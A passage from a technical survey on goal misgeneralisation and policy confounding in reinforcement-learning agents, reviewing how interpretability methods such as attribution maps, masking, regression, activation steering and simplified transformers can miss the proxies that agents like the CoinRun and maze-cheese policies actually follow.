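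A policy π confounds a representation if, for some states s and s′ and some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a), or

P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a).

R^π is the reward and P^π is the probability of the next representation. On the left, both refer only to states that the policy visits. The "do" on the right means fixing the kept variables at the same values and considering every state that has those values, visited or not. A confounded representation gives correct predictions in the states the policy visits and wrong ones elsewhere. Suau and colleagues prove that if a π-Markov representation contains only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one, then π confounds it.

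*Breaking Habits* uses a version of Key2Door, a gridworld consisting of a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent observes its location, numbered from 0 to 6, and whether it has the key. Opening the door earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01. Training episodes start at location 2, so an agent that takes the direct route always has the key when it reaches location 6. On that route, location 6 predicts a reward of 1 for moving right. If the agent is instead placed at location 6, written do(location = 6), the reward may also be 0 because the agent might not have the key. An agent that relies on location alone will fail if it starts there, because it will go straight to the door without getting the key.

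Training does little to correct this habit because the agent usually has the key when it visits location 6. It has the key on 83.2% of those visits even when it moves at random, and on 99.9% when it picks the best action 90% of the time.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in a harder version of Key2Door, in which the agent has to remember whether it has picked up the key, and tested them from a start near the door. The return of PPO agents in this test first rose, then fell as they settled on one route. DQN agents stayed optimal. DQN keeps a store of past experience, so it continues to learn from the varied routes of earlier policies. When the store held only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, DQN's performance in the test also got worse. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones solved the problem in the maze with the coloured signal, described earlier, but not in Key2Door.

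They also tested directly whether the agent relied on the signal in that maze. They switched the signal from green to purple in the agent's remembered observations, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the action probabilities shifted. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a large effect just before the goals. By 100,000 steps, this effect had disappeared and the signal mattered only at the start. The agent had learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped, so training itself had removed an input there that the task still requires when the agent leaves its usual path.

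The smallest sufficient set may contain a variable that is unnecessary for the general task. In another of their examples, the agent sees its location and a clock while crossing a grid. If it always starts in the same place and takes the same route, it can choose each move from the clock alone.

*Breaking Habits* attributes part of the problem to how PPO uses advantages. PPO adjusts the probability of each action according to its advantage, A = Q − V, where Q is the expected return after the action and V is the average return given what the agent takes into account. Suppose the agent considers only its location and is at location 6. Moving right with the key has an advantage of 0.305 if the agent usually acts at random, but only 0.006 if it picks the best action 90% of the time. For moving right without the key, the advantage goes from −0.695 to −0.994. As the policy improves, each example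 of the familiar case, with the key, therefore has less influence on training, while each example of the rare and informative case, without the key, has more.

Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, which cancels this effect. Agents trained without rescaling did well off their usual path in all three gridworlds tested, while those trained with it failed in Key2Door. All three gridworlds were built to produce policy confounding, so it isn't clear how much leaving out rescaling would help in larger tasks.

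### Deleting inputs from a finished network

Research on image classifiers shows how different the results can be when the network stays fixed. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took trained networks and repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. They were looking for a smallest set of pixels S that satisfies

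f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where f is the network's confidence, x_S is the image with all other pixels masked, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, networks were about as accurate with a selected 5% of the pixels as with whole images. With a random 5%, their accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. People shown the selected 5% classified only 19.2% of the images correctly. On the larger ImageNet collection, the selected pixels often lay near the borders. In one image of a pizza, they mostly showed the plate and the table.

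Carter and colleagues then gave the selected pixels to other networks. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random initial weights, had an accuracy of 25.8% on the same subsets. New networks trained on such subsets reached 95.0%. High accuracy after retraining therefore does not show that other networks can use these pixels without retraining.

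The retraining result may also overstate how much information the pixels contain. The selection procedure chose the pixels that best supported the first network's answer, so a new network may be able to learn to infer that answer from their arrangement.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to agents. They froze a trained agent and trained a second network to produce a mask m that dims parts of the image s, minimising

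½ ‖π(m·s) − π(s)‖² + α ‖m‖₁.

The first term keeps the agent's actions close to its original actions, so this tests fidelity. The second term penalises the visible area, and a larger α hides more of the observation.

One of their agents learned to follow a lane on a plain map in a driving simulator. On nine of ten maps, it earned more reward with masked images than with full ones. The agent was the same in both cases, so something in the hidden regions must have been making its actions worse. When it failed on unfamiliar maps, the mask had shifted from the white line at the edge of the road to the grass and a lake, which makes the scenery a good candidate for a direct test. The method has the same weakness as the pixel subsets, because the masking network sees the whole image and the shape of its mask can pass on information. Dimming also turns hidden pixels black, and the relevant objects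 in the game Tennis were already black, so Shi and colleagues had to brighten the image first.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, avoid having to choose a replacement value. For an agent N in a state v, they look for a set of inputs E such that

if x_i = v_i for every i in E, then N(x) = N(v), for all possible x.

The inputs outside E may take any value, including combinations that never occurred in training. The program starts with all inputs and drops one whenever a verification tool proves that the remaining inputs still determine the action. This method can tell correlated features apart. If an agent acts only on a proxy p, the intended feature g alone can't explain its action, because the tool will find a case with the same g and a different p where the action changes.

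The sets are not unique, though. For runs of up to 14 steps in a gridworld, dropping inputs one at a time left 18 on average, while the smallest possible sets averaged 7. Over several steps, the tool checks only changes that the rules of the environment allow. If an input can't change between steps, fixing it once is enough, so it may be missing from the set for a later step even though the network still uses it there. Verification is also slow, and these agents had only eight or nine inputs per step.

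### Robots with blank instructions

Later experiments removed a whole input from much larger agents. Vision-language-action models control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, and usually learn by imitating demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that when one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, was tested with an empty instruction, its performance hardly changed on a set of tasks with different objects and fell significantly only on a set of longer tasks. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a similar model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, against 47.8% for a model with instructions.

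In many of these tasks the scene alone shows what to do, which may explain why the instruction hardly seemed to matter in either result. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports the same deletion on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. With an empty instruction, every model tested succeeded in fewer than one in ten episodes. When the researchers replaced the instruction with one for another of the ten tasks, the models carried out that other task in 76% to 99% of episodes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction when nothing else identified the task but ignored it when the layout did.

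An input that looks dispensable can still cause errors. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a model that often reaches for the place where an object stood during training, even after someone has moved it. The intended feature is the object's current position in the image, and the proxy is the object's name, which went with a fixed position in training. The instruction affects the arm's movements both by helping the model find the named object in the image and by feeding directly into the part of the network that generates the movements.

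Zhang and colleagues cut the direct route without retraining the model. In familiar scenes, the arm still reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes, so the route seemed unnecessary. After they moved the objects, the intact model reached the requested object in 29 of 200 episodes, and cutting the direct route raised this to 64. Cutting the route through the image lowered it to 0. So the model was using the object's current position, but the direct route often overrode it.

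An analyst who tested only familiar scenes would have deleted the direct route as unnecessary, without learning that it sent the arm to the wrong place. Even without it, the arm still missed the moved object in 136 of 200 episodes. In a broader test with moved objects, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of successful reaches from 22.0% to 52.6% by suppressing the direct route and amplifying the one through the image.

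## Coins and mazes: agents whose proxy was already known

If researchers already know which proxy an agent follows, they can check whether a simple description of the agent reveals it. Langosco and colleagues created several such agents by modifying games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels, far too many to memorise, but in every level some proxy accompanied the goal.

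### Four agents and their proxies

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent usually went past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. The table shows this experiment and three others.

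| Game | Rewarded goal | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Coin anywhere, not just at the right-hand end | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Cheese anywhere, not just in the top right corner | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with lines | Reach a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem instead | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
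| Keys and chests | Open chests, using up one key each time | Twice as many keys as chests, instead of half as many | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In the last game, keys were scarce during training, so picking up every one made sense. In the test, half of them were useless. The agent sometimes tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. It apparently responded to the picture of a key wherever one appeared.

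When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin much less often in the test, and a larger share reduced misses further. In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward.

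The CoinRun agent seems to have responded to the coin a little. Even an agent that can't see the coin will sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss it. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than that.

### Moving right or heading for the wall

An agent that runs to the end of every level could be heading for the wall there or simply moving right. The wall would be a proxy in the observation, while moving right is a habit of action. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was moving right.

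The same network also has an output called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training but does not choose actions. The critic had learned a different proxy. Its estimate peaked when the agent was touching the wall and fell after the agent passed through. Across 950 images from different parts of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Explaining the critic can therefore reveal a proxy that the policy doesn't follow.

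A habit such as moving right is also harder to spot in a simplified policy than a target such as the wall. If the agent were heading for the wall, an extracted decision tree could contain a test on the wall's position. Moving right needs no such test, so it would appear only as the default action when no obstacle is nearby. The reader would have to notice that the tree contains no test involving the coin.

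A tree fitted to training levels might even include the coin, in a rule such as "if the coin is to the right, move right", because this matches what the agent does whenever a coin is on the screen. The screen scrolls with the agent, and in training the coin never appears behind the agent, so the recorded games contain no state that could show whether it would turn back for the coin.

In the mazes, no single direction leads to the goal. An agent heading for the corner must use the image to work out where it is and which corridors lead to the corner, so its proxy is in the observation.

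### What attribution found in CoinRun

Before anyone had published the coin failure, researchers examined in detail the network of another CoinRun agent, which failed in only about one level in 200. They wanted to know which objects the agent recognised and how these affected the critic, which in this game estimates the agent's chance of reaching the coin.

They used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Instead of the raw pixels, they took a layer in the middle of the network, where the pixels had already been combined into objects. Their method, integrated gradients, raises all the activations in this layer from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each one along the way:

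attribution = A ⊙ ∫ ∇F(αA) dα, with α going from 0 to 1.

Here A is the list of activations, F is the function that turns them into the critic's estimate, ∇F is the sensitivity of the estimate to each activation, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The attributions add up to the actual estimate minus the estimate with all activations at zero.

The layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the whole image. To make the results readable, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, a form of dimensionality reduction, to find a few combinations of channels that reproduce most of the attributions. They then looked up the pieces of game screen that activated each combination most. Some combinations responded to coins, others to buzzsaws, enemies or the edges of platforms. This method simplifies the description of the network without changing the agent, so there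 is no new policy that might have learned something else.

The researchers checked part of this description by removing the buzzsaw combination from the input to the next layer, which should have left the agent unable to detect buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures hardly changed. But when they made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the description had missed.

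Coins mostly had positive attributions, meaning that a coin on the screen raised the critic's estimate. Once, the network apparently mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. When other researchers later put the same agent into levels with moved coins, it ran to the end and collected the coin only by accident, although the attributions had suggested that it was looking for the coin. In the researchers' own agent, a coin away from the end of the level generally no longer had a positive attribution.

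The analysis contained a clue that could have helped predict the failure. One of the combinations responded to long walls, and the researchers noted that a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. If the end of the level should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same result in every training level, but they give different results when the coin is somewhere else.

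An analyst who noticed this could have thought of moving the coin. But the attributions could not have replaced that test, because they measured the effect of a coin in its usual surroundings. They also explained the critic, whereas the agent's actions come from the policy. Langosco and colleagues made simpler attribution maps for their own agent's critic and found that the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. From the maps alone, they concluded only that the wall appeared to matter more. *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of research problems, still lists as an open question whether such techniques could predict the failure.

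One easy experiment that might have helped was to blind the agent to coins, as the researchers had blinded it to buzzsaws. An agent that simply runs right would still finish nearly every ordinary level, which would have been a strong hint that it didn't need to see the coin.

### Testing importance maps by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used importance maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

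Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game. The resulting screens still follow the game's rules for drawing objects, unlike the blurred screens used to make many importance maps.

Atrey and colleagues first tested Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Agents are often said to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the maps did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's importance in the maps therefore depended on its position. The test did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at tunnels in the places where its own games usually produced them.

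The result for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, is more relevant to proxies. There the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the agent's own figure. A player has no need to look at the score, but Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that always takes the same route could use the score to tell how far along it is. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

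- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They fixed it for the whole game.
- They made it count down from 3,000.

All four changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, often because it died earlier. The agent therefore relied on the score, although a strange number on the screen might also have confused it in other ways. The maps looked much the same in all four conditions, and changes in the importance of the score were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27). The maps had pointed to a real proxy, but they gave almost no indication of how much changing it would reduce the reward.

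The third explanation, that enemies in Amidar become more important as they approach the player, came from watching the importance maps and was wrong. Atrey and colleagues found no substantial relation between distance and importance in 1,000 frames of play, or when they moved the enemies themselves. They recommend using importance maps to come up with hypotheses, which then need separate tests.

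Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed the maze agent at equal distances from the cheese and the top right of the maze. The map highlighted the area near the cheese, but the agent set off in the opposite direction. A highlight shows that something affects the agent's choice, but that effect can be to make the agent move away from it.

Trim and Grayston wondered whether the agent was using the corner as a stop on its way to the cheese. But when they started the agent in the corner, it had less than a 10% chance of moving towards the cheese. They examined only a few mazes by hand, so it is hard to know how typical these cases are.

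### Predicting cheese or corner from three distances

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the same kind of agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads towards the top right corner. Mini and colleagues used statistics to test whether a few features of the maze could predict which it would do.

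Mini and colleagues generated 10,000 mazes with the cheese in random places and ran the agent once in each. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to any square. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at a square they call the decision square. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its usual region. This left 5,239 runs, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

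They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Of 11 features, they settled on three:

log(P / (1 − P)) = 1.355 − 1.405 d₁ − 0.577 d₂ − 0.516 d₃.

P is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese. d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, d₂ is the number of steps along the path from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three weights are negative, so the agent is less likely to reach cheese that is far from the corner or from the decision square.

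The distances must have been rescaled before fitting, because raw distances of ten or twenty squares would make P almost zero. If one unit is a standard deviation, the agent has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese when all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner, with the other distances unchanged, lowers this to 49%.

On held-out mazes, the regression was right 82.4% of the time. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the regression removed more than a third of the errors. It is a useful description of the agent, but it leaves much of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

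The individual weights are less reliable, because the distances are strongly correlated. Removing d₁ lowers accuracy to 75.9%, but removing either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues think d₃ matters because the agent responds to cheese that looks close, even if the path to it is long. The evidence for this is mixed. They describe the sign of d₃'s weight as stable, but it is positive in their regression with six features and zero or positive for four of the 13 networks they compared, which were trained with different cheese regions.

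The regression could work only because the test mazes separated the cheese from the corner. In the training mazes, a competent agent nearly always ends up at the cheese, so there would have been almost no variation to predict. Including mazes without a decision square would also have made the result less clear. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, an agent heading for the corner reaches the cheese anyway, and the run counts as a success. Mini and colleagues could mark the decision squares and select the right mazes only because they already knew that the corner was the proxy.

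### Moving the cheese inside the network

A regression shows which mazes go with which outcome, but not what the network computes. Mini and colleagues therefore looked at a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high activations at the position of the cheese.

Researchers tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, swaps with the cheese in the same place changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

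Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the agent's action probabilities along the path to the target, so an agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 however long the path is. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Placing real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

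The evidence about the corner is weaker. Mini and colleagues recorded how the layer's activations changed when they opened a path to the extreme top right of a maze. Adding this difference to the network made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. In the equivalent experiment with the cheese, subtracting the difference made the agent far less likely to go to the cheese, while adding it had no effect.

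This agent relies on the cheese but is also drawn towards the corner. A simplified policy that kept only one of these influences would misrepresent the agent in many of the mazes where they conflict.

### The same training with a different seed

All these results describe particular trained networks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether another agent trained the same way would have the same preferences. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

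Ramanauskas and Şimşek started with the agent that had learned to reach a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line, which had looked like a preference for colour over shape. They noticed that the game shrinks each image before the agent gets it, and that the lines disappeared about half the time, compared with about 20% for the gems. The agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line, so they built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. Training an agent there took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

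In this maze, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent in 1,000 mazes with two objects. Most agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem. Nearly all the agents could navigate well.

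This is because the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it uses red, it can detect the yellow gem but has trouble with the green line, whereas an agent that uses green can detect both, and its preference for the line may then come from the shape.

Further tests supported this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with a black background and made them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split about evenly, although many had no strong preference. How much an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line. Something else must explain the rest, and one agent seems to have relied partly on shape, because it preferred the green line to the red line and the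 red line to the yellow gem.

A simplified policy with "colour" and "shape" as its inputs would have missed all this. It would probably have shown that the agent goes for yellow things, when the agent was responding to brightness in one channel. As with the Pong trees, the result depends on which variables the analyst provides.

Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation that is true of one trained network may not hold after retraining with a different seed.

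This is a serious problem for any method that simplifies an agent by retraining it. If agents settle on the red or green channel about equally often, a small retrained agent will use the same channel as the original only about half the time. It could match the original's score yet rely on a different proxy. Training it to copy the original's actions doesn't necessarily help, because both channels lead to the same actions in the training mazes.

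### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent's preferences can also depend on what it learned before its current task. In Brown and Young's experiments, described earlier, agents trained on one object and then another still valued the first object's features after the second stage, even if the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more important and the agents learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

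Brown and Young built a small model to predict such effects. It gives each object a value

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's colour and shape as zeros and ones, and w contains ten numbers that change during training. The matrix S describes how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses it with others. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to choose it. Training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ:

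new w = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The fraction contains the value that is still missing, and the rest of the formula distributes it over the features of the goal.

For example, suppose the target is 4, all features are equally easy to learn, and the network never confuses them. An agent first learns to reach a red cross, so red and cross each get a value of 2. Then it learns to reach a red ring. This object already has a value of 2 because it is red, so the formula splits the remaining 2 equally between red and ring. Red now has a value of 3 and ring a value of 1. If the agent had trained only on the red ring, ring would have had a value of 2.

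The cross keeps its value of 2 throughout. At the end, a red cross is worth 5 and a red ring 4, so the agent would prefer its old goal to the one it was just trained on. Nobody would notice this in the second set of mazes, because they contain no crosses.

The model uses 57 settings shared across 298 agents, each with a 4.8-million-parameter network. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than any alternative they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less on average than in individual cases. The model can reveal preferences for particular features, even though it doesn't play the game, because its data come from tests that separate those features.

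Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the large number of similar training histories partly makes up for this. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, some of the differences between individual agents may be due to the seed rather than to training history.

Leftover goals are a particular problem for distillation. *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* suggests training a second, possibly smaller network to copy an agent's outputs, then working out how the copy works. Its author guesses that reinforcement learning leaves many "vestigial organs" in a network, parts that were useful early in training but no longer are. The copy would lack these parts and might be easier to understand.

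The vestigial parts, such as the value of the cross in the example above, may be the most important ones for someone looking for proxies. If the copy learns only from mazes with red rings, nothing in its training will give it a preference for crosses, while the original would still go for a red cross if one appeared. An analyst who knows the agent's training history can include its old goals in the copy's training mazes. If the analyst doesn't know that history, the copy may lack some of the agent's proxies.

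## Simplified transformers that match the original only on familiar data

A simplified network can lose some of the original's behavior even without retraining. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified small language models one component at a time, leaving the rest unchanged. Most of the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar data, but not on some new kinds of data. These models aren't policies, because they predict the next symbol in a sequence. But how often the two versions' predictions agree is still a measure of fidelity, just as agreement between actions would be for an agent.

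### Matching brackets with attention

In the main task, a model completes sequences of nested brackets. There are 20 types of bracket, and each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. After ( [ ] { [ ], for example, the only possible closing bracket is }. One can find it by tracking the depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Here the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, and the bracket to close is the most recent opening bracket at depth 2, which is {.

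The models are transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. A transformer moves information between positions in a sequence with components called attention heads. For each position, a head calculates two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The score of position j for position i is the product of the query at i and the key at j, multiplied entry by entry and added up:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j).

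A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of j = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, l)), summed over all positions l up to i.

The head then passes on a mixture of the information at these positions in proportion to their weights.

The bracket models have two layers with one head each, and each key and query contains 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues trained them on 200,000 sequences with brackets nested at most 10 deep. The trained models resemble an algorithm that people had written for this task. The first layer's head helps compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second layer's head uses the depth to find the bracket to close. The simplifications apply only to the second head.

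| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Types of bracket, but not the order of opening and closing | About 100% |
| Unseen structures | Order of opening and closing | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depths | Deeper nesting, up to 20 levels | About 75% |

These figures cover only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners.

### Three ways to simplify a head

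- Projection. Friedman and colleagues collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences. They used singular value decomposition, a standard statistical method, to find the directions (singular vectors) that capture most of the variation, and kept only the part of each key and query that lies along the first few.
- Clustering. They sorted the keys from the same sample into groups of similar keys, and did the same with the queries. They then replaced each key or query with the centre of the nearest group.
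- Single-position attention. They gave all the weight to the position with the highest score and none to the others.

Projection and clustering depend on the training data, because the sample determines the directions and the centres. Single-position attention needs no data.

Researchers often use projection and clustering to see what a network is doing. For the bracket model, plots of the first few directions suggested that the second head matches positions of equal depth. This was broadly right, but those directions weren't enough to reproduce the head's behaviour on new data.

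The projected model kept only four of the 32 dimensions, yet it agreed with the original in nearly 100% of cases on seen structures. On unseen structures it diverged considerably from the original, which was still nearly always right. Clustering produced the same pattern. Someone who tested only seen structures would therefore think four dimensions explain the head, and would underestimate how well the original generalises.

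On unseen structures, the simplified heads tended to choose a position that was too early by an even number of places. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of brackets between them, and whether the depth is odd or even stands out clearly in the keys and queries. The mistakes help show that the simplified heads kept this coarse feature but lost some of the information about exact depth. A reader of the simplified model could easily conclude that the original relies mainly on whether the depth is odd or even, a proxy that narrows the candidates without identifying the right one.

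On the deeper sequences, Friedman and colleagues compared the original model with a simplified version that kept eight dimensions. At depths within the training range, the two made similar mistakes, often choosing a bracket two levels too high or too low. But at depths 11 and 12, beyond that range, the simplified model did poorly in cases where the original succeeded, so it could not explain the original's behaviour there.

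Single-position attention matched the original closely on both seen and unseen structures and diverged only on deeper sequences, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplification can therefore match the original on one kind of new data but not on another.

### The same gap in computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection experiment with larger models with four layers of four heads each. They trained these models to predict the next character in Java functions whose brackets were at most three levels deep, then tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified each head separately and looked at characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models' predictions matched the original's consistently less often in the other languages than in Java.

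The gap was larger when a model had to close a bracket or repeat a name from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords. One attention head had an unusually large effect on repeated names. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to be part of an induction head mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. An average over all heads and characters would have hidden most of this drop.

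There was no gap on a new test set of Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code usually shows which bracket comes next. In another experiment, models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. There was a small gap for longer sequences, but none for new combinations with the verb "jump". Earlier research found that models which handle these combinations well represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to the familiar verbs would probably work for "jump" too.

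### Strong features and weak ones

One of the two explanations Friedman and colleagues offer for the gaps is that directions fitted to shallow sequences may not capture how the network represents deeper ones. In their plots, the new depths appeared roughly where expected but closer together, perhaps because the network separates them along directions that the projection had removed.

The other is that projection keeps the features that vary most, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, with networks that received 32 zeros and ones and had to report two unrelated features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, but the easy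 feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%, according to the follow-up *Representation biases* by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025).

When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two strongest directions in this layer, a network's outputs for the easy feature were still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into still weaker directions. This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the difference. In some of their image experiments, though, the bias reversed.

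A proxy is often easier to learn than the intended feature. If it also accounts for more of the variation, projection will tend to keep the proxy and drop the intended feature, even when the original policy uses both.

A feature can be negligible on familiar data but decisive elsewhere, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each key and query consists of a strong feature, which is 3 or −3, and a weak one, which is 0.5 or −0.5. The weak feature accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The current query is (3, 0.5). In familiar sequences, only one key has a strong feature of 3, so it scores about 18 points higher than the others whether or not we delete the weak feature. Suppose a new sequence has two such keys, (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). The original head scores them 9.25 and 8.75, so the correct key, (3, 0.5), ranks first. After projection onto the strong feature, both keys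 score 9, and the head gives them equal weight.

### How a simplified model can look better

Single-position attention instead removes the small weights on every position except the one with the highest weight. These hardly affect the prediction on familiar sequences. On more deeply nested sequences, the original model sometimes gave the right bracket the highest weight but put so much weight on other brackets that its prediction was wrong. Single-position attention was more accurate in these cases.

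*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) gives a possible reason. If all attention scores lie between m and M, no weight among n positions can exceed exp(M − m)/n, so the weights have to spread out as sequences get longer. For example, if the right position scores 5 points more than every other, it gets 94% of the weight with ten positions but only 60% with a hundred. Sequences with deeper nesting also tend to be longer, so this effect may have contributed to the original's errors.

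Both errors come from removing something that has little effect on familiar data. On new data, the simplified model does worse than the original if the removed part would have helped, and better if it would have done harm. The same could happen with a policy. Suppose a policy mostly follows the intended feature, but a weakly represented proxy sometimes changes its decision. Projection could remove the proxy, and the simplified policy would then pass a distinguishing test that the original fails. If the intended feature is the weakly represented one, the simplified policy could fail a test that the original passes.

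In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict California house prices from data on the middle 80% of incomes, then trained a linear formula to imitate the network. Within that range, the formula captured about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions, a measure of its fidelity, and predicted prices less accurately than the network did. In the lowest tenth of incomes, fidelity fell to 29%. In the highest tenth, it stayed at about 65%, but the formula predicted prices better than the network, a reversal that an analyst could not have detected from fidelity alone.

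### Later tests on networks

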